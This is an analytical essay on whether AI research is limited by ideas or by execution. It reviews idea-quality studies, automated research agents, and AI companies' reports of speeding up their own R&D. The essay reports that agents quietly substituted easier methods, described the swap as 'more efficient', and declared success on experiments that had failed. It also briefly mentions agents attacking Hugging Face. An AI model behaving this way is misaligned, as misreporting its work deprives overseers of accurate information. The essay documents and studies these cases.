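Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. They also tried to improve the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, by testing 25 other configurations. Only two did better than their first attempt, and the best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. After that much effort it is reasonable to blame the idea, at least for models of this kind and size, but few ideas are tested in so many configurations.

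Zhao and colleagues tested each change with only one set of hyperparameters, because tuning every method separately would have made the comparison harder to interpret. This favours the baseline, since the field has spent years finding settings that suit it. Their version of one method, HyperConnections, was also incomplete because their software couldn't support part of the original design. This version scored 2 points below the baseline and failed to train in the larger model. The inventors had reported gains with the complete design, so this result is weak evidence against their idea.

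There is a practical argument for such strict tests. Narang and colleagues think that a truly useful improvement should work without much tuning, and a busy team may well prefer one that does. But a laboratory with cheap AI labour could tune many more ideas, and some that now count as failures might become worthwhile. Better execution would then increase the number of good ideas as well as the speed of testing.

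Poor execution can also make a weak idea look good. Wen and colleagues examined the original tests of Sophia, an optimiser whose inventors claimed it was twice as fast as AdamW. The inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With properly shuffled data, Sophia gave no significant speed-up in models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

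Even careful teams can reach different conclusions. Wen and colleagues found that Muon did better than a method called Mars, but another group that tested optimisers at about the same time found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other group updated its models after much smaller batches of text, which may have suited its smaller number of chips. How good an idea looks may therefore depend partly on how well it suits the available hardware.

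### Failures that nobody publishes

Re-tests also begin with an unusual set of ideas, because researchers seldom write papers about changes that didn't help. A published idea has usually worked at least once, when its inventor tested it. Schmidt and colleagues point out that most optimisers have been tested only in the paper that introduced them. Selection can also occur within a paper. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends that researchers report how many settings they tried for each optimiser and how they chose the final one, so that readers can judge whether a gain is robust.

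In a made-up example, researchers try 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are real improvements, and publish those that pass their tests. Suppose 40 of the 50 pass. If 10% of the other 950 also pass, 135 ideas are published, and a perfect re-test would confirm about 30% of them. If weak baselines let 40% of the 950 pass instead, 420 ideas are published and fewer than 10% are real improvements.

The true hit rate is 5% in both cases, so we can learn little about how often a new idea works from a re-test that confirms 10% or 30% of published ideas, unless we also know how many failures researchers left out. Both results are compatible with the rates of 2% and 5% that people attribute to Shazeer, and with quite different ones. Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction, because companies may keep their best ideas to themselves.

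The public record is much better evidence that candidate ideas are plentiful than that good ones are. More than a hundred optimisers had appeared by the time of Schmidt and colleagues' study, and researchers have kept proposing new ones even though AdamW is hard to beat. The number of good ideas among them is harder to establish, partly because nobody has tested most of them fairly. Experiments that assign ideas to researchers at random avoid part of this problem because they also record the failures.

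## Experiments that test ideas apart from their execution

To compare ideas fairly, researchers have to execute all of them equally well. They can assign the ideas at random to people who don't know where the ideas came from, or give every idea to the same AI coding system. Using an AI system makes testing cheap enough to include even unpromising ideas.

### Ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared human and AI ideas that nobody had yet carried out. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one new idea each, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means changing the instructions a language model receives without retraining it. Another model rewrote the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing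 which ones people had written.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI system's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. They also expected the AI system's ideas to work slightly better, but that difference could easily be due to chance. For a third group of ideas, Si himself chose the best of the AI system's ideas instead of relying on the system's ranking. Those ideas averaged 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the system's choices and 4.68 for the researchers' ideas.

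The comparison put the researchers at a disadvantage. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The AI system had written 4,000 ideas for each topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest.

Only about 200 of those 4,000 ideas were distinct. The system increasingly repeated itself, even though its instructions listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it to avoid them. Two hundred ideas are still more than most teams could test, but asking the same model for more would have added very few. When Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, used AI to simulate 12 months of AI research, the simulated papers were also less diverse and less novel than the ones people wrote.

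Reviewers also disagreed a lot about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 72% for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference where reviewers can see experimental results. Overall scores closely followed how exciting a proposal seemed and were almost unrelated to how feasible it was.

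### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

For the second stage, reported in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher chose topics and was then randomly assigned an idea, without knowing whether it came from a human or an AI. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each researcher had up to three months and wrote a short paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing the source of the ideas.

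| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, and lower afterward. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be chance. But AI ideas lost between 1 and 2 points on each measure and human ideas lost at most 0.6, and that difference is much too large to be chance. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI system's ideas more than the researchers' ideas, though it doesn't prove that the researchers' ideas were better.

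The reviewers changed their minds mainly because they saw results. When they read the proposals, they often assumed that the method would work and scored it on that basis. One reviewer wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Almost every review written after the experiments discussed how well the method had performed. For example, an AI-generated idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computation or worked only in narrow cases. They had mostly overlooked these problems in the proposals.

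Six of the AI proposals also called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate the results. That would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers who carried out the projects used automatic scoring instead, and at least one reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. When Si and colleagues left out these six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

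These results are strong evidence against choosing ideas by reading proposals. Scores before execution only weakly predicted scores afterwards, and among the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were negatively correlated. A laboratory that funded the highest-rated proposals would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better results. The reviewers were experienced researchers, so the most likely explanation is that a proposal doesn't contain enough information to show whether the idea will work.

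The execution wasn't perfectly equal. People spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas, though reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality. The study was also limited to ideas about prompting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model.

Tests of newer models have mostly gone back to judging ideas without executing them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts thought the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that the models had found weak directions rather than overlooked opportunities. They may be right, but nobody carried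 out the proposals, and reviewers might be especially likely to misjudge unusual ones.

### Picking the winner in advance

A laboratory can choose between two ideas if it can tell which is better, even without knowing exactly how good each one is. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (a different Wen from the one who compared optimisers). They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and asked which had done better on most of the source paper's benchmarks.

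Twenty-five experts, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact raised this to 60%. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

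Wen and colleagues then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. This system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and the other models scored about 50%. That score may slightly understate their ability, because an answer counted as wrong if the model's choice changed when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order. Guessing at random each time would score only 25% under that rule.

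The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and they would surely think for longer before committing weeks of work. The pairs also came from published papers, so someone had usually already found at least one of the two ideas promising. For a harder test, Wen and colleagues used 33 comparisons from the ideas that researchers had carried out at Stanford, which were all unpublished at the time. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 63.6% of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

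In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether better predictions lead to better research. Their research agent could propose far more solutions than it could run. Adding a second model to choose among the proposals by judgement alone raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, a gain of about 4%. Letting that model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729, about 7% above the original. These gains are modest, but the agent's original way of choosing may already have been fairly good.

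Agents can now propose worthwhile experiments more easily than they can rank them. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six current models seven recent papers and asked for five small follow-up experiments on each, once from a single agent and once from a team of agents. The agents ranked their proposals, and a separate AI system then tried to carry out all 415 of them. AI judges considered 194 of the experiments (47%) sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

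The agents' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have. But Kanke found no evidence that following the rankings was better than running whichever experiment the agent had written down first. Perhaps the agents think of their best idea first, in which case ranking would add little.

The models also tend to propose the same ideas. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same experiment. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) compared the directions that eight models preferred with the ones the papers' authors had chosen, and found that the models often departed from the authors in the same ways. If models' ideas overlap like this, a laboratory that ran more models would get fewer additional ideas than it might expect.

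Kanke's data also show that a hit rate depends on the threshold for success, even when the idea and findings are much the same. Each agent had to set its threshold in advance. Four proposals tested whether a model's own mistakes do more harm than random mistakes of the same size. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth required 8 points and failed. The AI reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis.

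One way to test AI judges is to compare their preferences with those of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, while the paper estimates that human researchers would agree with each other 77% of the time. A reader of the paper calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the model had enough time to form a considered opinion. The larger problem is that agreeing with experts is not the same as being right, since some experts have done no better than chance.

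### Choosing the next experiment

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked out 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed several Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

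The test is biased against the researchers because it includes only moments when they had chosen badly. Anthropic acknowledges this and also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, where the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge doesn't automatically favour other Claude models, though it could still miss the same problems they miss.

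If Mythos Preview won 64% of comparisons when the researcher had chosen badly and 20% when the researcher had chosen well, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. Experienced researchers presumably choose badly less often than that, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do.

Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the AI's would have, and the Stanford results show how unreliable such guesses can be. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments and judged with the same bias. The rise supports Favaro and Clark's view that this kind of judgement is improving.

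*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research ideas by running every proposed experiment. It gave people and AI models eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. The person or model described an experiment in words, and a separate AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The people were 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human standard.

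They measured judgement by how much compute it saved. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On these tasks, replacing the best expert with Opus 5.5 would save about as much time as using a chip 2.3 times as fast. This is the most direct evidence so far that better choices can make up for a shortage of experiment compute.

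The multiplier leaves out the compute that a model uses to think. A model can reason at great length before each experiment, so it partly replaces compute for experiments with compute for reasoning. Even so, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The experts also had to design their experiments and interpret the results without AI assistance, which most of them now use.

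The models' progress also looks less dramatic when measured by their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much compute they used. These relative scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up, while the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Recent models have become much quicker at matching experts, but they haven't pulled ahead of them at a similar rate.

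Opus 5.5 beat the best experts in this test, yet Kanke found little evidence that agents using the same model can rank their own proposals. Feedback may explain the difference. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the model gets the result of each experiment before designing the next one, whereas Kanke's agents had to rank all five proposals before any of them was run. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves and picked ones with quick, reliable scores. A model could be excellent at reaching a goal it is given and still be poor at deciding which goals are worthwhile.

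### Learning from results

If it is hard to predict which ideas will work, a laboratory could test many of them and build on the ones that do. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system for this. An AI model proposes a batch of ideas, the system writes the code and runs the experiments, and the model receives the results before proposing the next batch. Part of each batch combines earlier ideas that beat the baseline, and the rest has to be new.

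They tried this on two tasks. One was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, with 50 ideas in each batch. The other was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, with 80 ideas in each batch.

| | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the small language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

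The human result in mathematics comes from the best student in a Stanford class that worked on the same problem, so the system did about as well as a very good student. In the speedrun it fell far short of the human record, though contestants had set that record by building on one another's improvements for much longer than ten rounds.

When GPT-5 proposed 240 speedrun ideas in three batches and saw each batch's results before proposing the next, its best idea beat the best of 240 that it proposed without seeing any results. Running experiments therefore improved the ideas as well as showing which were better.

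But of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 stopped improving early. Sonnet found the best mathematics result in only the second round, by removing two corrections from the standard training method and carefully tuning the settings.

Most of the ideas were probably bad. In mathematics, the ideas that required new code, rather than just different settings, averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% depending on the model, which is worse than the unchanged baseline. In the speedrun, such ideas also made the average result worse. The gains came from a few good ideas that the system found by testing hundreds.

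Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to generate better ideas by rewarding it when its ideas got good results. This improved its average idea but not its best ones. By the end, 119 of the 128 speedrun ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. Ideas the model produced after longer reasoning were more likely to fail when the system tried to code them, so the training apparently led the model to produce fewer of them. Weak execution can therefore make a system's ideas worse as well as slower to test.

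The choice of coder can distort comparisons between models' ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran 84% of its own mathematics ideas, but when GPT-5 did the coding, only 42% of Sonnet's ideas ran. Even using the same coder for every idea can be unfair if it interprets some models' ideas more accurately than others'.

The clearest case of repeated testing beating human ideas comes from AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and agreeing with a user who is wrong. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They could train a model for about 30 minutes to test each method.

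For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers never saw how their ideas had done and so couldn't improve them. The agents also had about 150 scored methods for each problem, while the researchers had about four ideas, so the agents would probably have won even if the researchers' ideas were just as good on average. The highest of 150 noisy scores will be partly due to luck. Even without noise, if all the methods and ideas were random draws from the same pool, the agents would have the best one on each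 problem 97% of the time and would win all seven contests 82% of the time.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. A good starting idea may matter little when agents can abandon it and try many others. All the agents had also read a survey of the literature, so even those that chose their own direction had human ideas to draw on.

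Variety didn't seem to matter much either. On the problem of agreeing with users, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. Across the ten problems, scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. In two extra runs, the agents could test only ideas that an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in a separate test of behaviour one did much better than before and the other did worse.

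### Which claim the results support

These experiments support the claim that candidate ideas are plentiful, but not that good ones are. The typical new idea in the mathematics experiment did harm, and even the researchers' ideas at Stanford averaged only about 4 out of 10 after people carried them out. AI systems also repeat themselves so much that they produce far fewer distinct ideas than proposals.

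The claim that execution limits progress holds up well for problems that can be scored quickly and reliably. On such problems, a system with mediocre judgement can make up for it by running hundreds of tests. AI systems already do the coding in these experiments, so the remaining limit is mostly the compute and time needed for testing, and better choices of what to test reduce both. When a single test takes weeks on thousands of chips, or nobody agrees on what counts as success, a laboratory can't try 150 methods and keep the best. It has to choose with much less feedback, and none of these experiments shows that people or AI systems can do that well.

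## What happened when AI systems took over much of the execution

During 2025 and 2026, AI companies handed much of their own coding, debugging and running of experiments to AI systems. This is a natural test of whether a shortage of labour for these tasks was holding research back. If the limit was instead a lack of chips or good ideas, making that labour plentiful should have made little difference.

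Progress seems to have sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR thought that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The speedup was still much smaller than the productivity gain perceived by staff who used Anthropic's best unreleased model, who believed it made them about 12 times as productive.

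This is an imperfect test because these companies were also buying more chips and changing how they trained their models. AI systems have taken over only part of execution, and they have also begun to help a little with ideas.

### How much of the execution AI systems do

Most of the figures come from the companies that sell these systems. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity and not quality.

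Anthropic repeats one test with each new model, which allows a cleaner comparison. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model, and has to speed up the program as much as possible while making sure it still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The possible gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so there is no reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in a real training run. The improvement between models is still large, but it is on a task where someone else has already chosen the goal and the measure of success.

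People still set most of the goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, list the important decisions in each, and judge whether the user or Claude made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

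Most of these users weren't AI researchers, and the study left out agents that run without anyone in the conversation, which presumably make more of the decisions. Still, it gives some idea of what limits people when coding takes little effort. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs fully succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowledge of the subject made a bigger difference. When a session ran into trouble, users the model rated as experts fully succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

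OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depends heavily on the kind of task, as the table shows. Two of the table's figures come from a Russian account of the same report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

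| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Owen's interviewees correctly expected monitoring to be among the easier tasks to automate. They also expected analysing results to be harder to automate than most engineering, but OpenAI's reported success rates are higher for analytical work (58%) than for building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Researchers may be giving agents only the simpler analyses, however, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changes as the models improve.

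Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. It rates each kind of research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude can therefore lead a task that it didn't choose. It had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

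Execution therefore takes much less human work than it did in 2024, but it still needs people. If an agent finishes 46% of half-day tasks, someone has to notice and fix the failures in the other 54%.

### What the staff think agents are worth

The fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. Respondents compared their output on projects they would have worked on anyway with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

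There are good reasons to treat self-reports with caution. The software developers in METR's randomised 2025 trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had actually made them 19% slower, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

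The 12-times figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's members and 30% of its compute. This is a better question than how many times as productive the agents make them, because people find that hard to estimate, while managers do have to choose between staff and compute.

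These answers imply much smaller gains than the polls do. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, agents must make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). If labour has a weight of one-third in research effort and compute two-thirds, as the salary estimate suggested, a team that would do as well as before with agents and 70% of its compute must have researchers about twice as productive, since (1/0.7)² is about 2.04.

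The two results agree surprisingly well, but the questions were hypothetical. Some people may have imagined going back to weaker agents instead of having none, which would understate the gain. Others may have thought of the disruption of suddenly losing tools they now rely on, which would overstate it.

OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, which suggests they find them valuable. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 50 H100s for a day. OpenAI's actual cost is lower, but the agents still take up a good deal of computing power that could otherwise run experiments.

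### When agents run a whole project

A research project involves many tasks done in sequence, so a mistake in one can ruin everything that follows. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to automate four machine learning projects from idea to finished paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas by combining pairs of published papers, planned the experiments and reviewed the results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Before choosing the four ideas, Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers who wrote the original papers whether the ideas were good and feasible.

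| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Getting AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners | Failed during execution | Departed from the plan, relied on familiar but outdated methods |
| Planning ahead in a simulation that includes chance events | Failed during evaluation | Departed from the plan, designed experiments poorly |
| Changing how a simulation learns to represent images | Failed during evaluation | Departed from the plan, relied on familiar but outdated methods |
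| Detecting attempts to get round a model's safety rules | Completed | Relied on familiar methods, lost track of earlier work |

All three failures involved what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, in which the agent quietly replaces the idea with something easier when it runs into difficulty. In the second project, the agent had to combine a learned simulation with a method that searches through possible futures. The training run reached its time limit after 1% of the planned steps. The agent then rewrote the program to use a simpler standard method, without finding out why training was so slow, and described the change as more efficient. Even if the new code had run perfectly, it would not have tested the original idea.

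The successful project found that a promising way to detect such attempts doesn't work reliably. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the paper, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. It is at least encouraging that agents could complete a project with a negative result, since Trehan and Chopra also found that the agents tended to declare success when an experiment had obviously failed.

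These three failures are weak evidence about whether the ideas were good, because the agents used models from 2025 and poor execution was still their main obstacle. By July 2026 agents had become much better at engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

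Two rejections are very little evidence, and a scientist who has spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. But the two studies together suggest that coding stopped being the main obstacle before research judgement did.

Agents do far better when they can measure their own success. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a group of agents had investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers study this partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Scores are expected to fall between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. A method's result is the share of that gap it recovers.

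For example, if the weak model scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

The agents not only executed the ideas but also produced them and decided which to pursue. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also had several times as many working hours as two people have in a week, so the comparison doesn't show that their ideas were better on average. And the method that scored 97% in the experiment didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, which is similar to Douglas's point that small-scale improvements can vanish when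 models grow.

### Did AI progress speed up?

Until the autumn of 2026, it was reasonable to think that AI progress had sped up little, if at all. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its Mythos Preview model scored 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, but the later Opus 4.7 scored only 1 point above that trend. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

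Later estimates were higher. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes how they rose within about six weeks. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR then estimated 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a higher figure mainly because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

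From August to October 2026, METR used unusually good access to examine test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and records of which staff had contributed which improvements. It also held about 15 interviews. It was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

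Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the decision on the grounds that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had an interest in appearing to make rapid progress.

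METR also pointed out weaknesses in the measurement. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI systems improve fastest, so it may exaggerate overall progress. Anthropic may have tried harder to do well on the tests it tracks. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. METR thought the true figure could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

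OpenAI's figures show less of a change. On its internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods. OpenAI also paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which probably slowed its progress.

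Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its researchers also had more compute by then, so coding agents may explain only part of the increase. It also says that such measures of activity don't by themselves show faster scientific progress.

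Averaging the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI would be a mistake because they were produced in such different ways. The estimate for Anthropic is the best available evidence because outsiders made it with access to internal data. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up substantially, but by much less than coding has. It is still uncertain whether the same is true across the industry.

### Why coding gained more than progress did

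Some of the difference probably exists only because people overstate the productivity gains. OpenAI's researchers valued their agents as if each person had become 1.7 to 2 times as productive. If labour has a weight of one-third, that would make progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, which is not far from the 17% in OpenAI's own figures. On this reading, the agents help individual researchers less than people say, and no gains are lost between the researcher and the company.

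Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that the gains are real and larger. If a researcher spends half the week coding and every project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. Since Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, their research output must have grown a lot, unless each project now uses more code. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and the estimated gain from coding agents was more than twofold in all of them.

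Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as before. Anthropic says that its staff now build exploratory tools and do long-postponed repairs that nobody would have attempted without AI. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were probably worth making, but not worth four years of an engineer's time, or someone would have made them already.

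Compute could explain why overall progress really does speed up less than individual researchers do. If labour again has a weight of one-third, researchers who are 12 times as productive would make progress only about 2.3 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling that METR estimated, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast by itself, and under the same formula researchers would have to be nearly six times as productive to produce that speedup.

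METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Even if the conclusion is right, more compute might still have helped, because a company can improve its models quickly and still get less out of its researchers than it would with twice the chips.

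Human review could also hold back progress if finished work has to wait for someone to check it, as has already happened with code at Anthropic. The company now has an automated reviewer, but it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so people still have to look for the rest. At OpenAI, TechRadar reports, work that agents have apparently finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Researchers then use some of the time they save on writing code to check whether it did what they asked.

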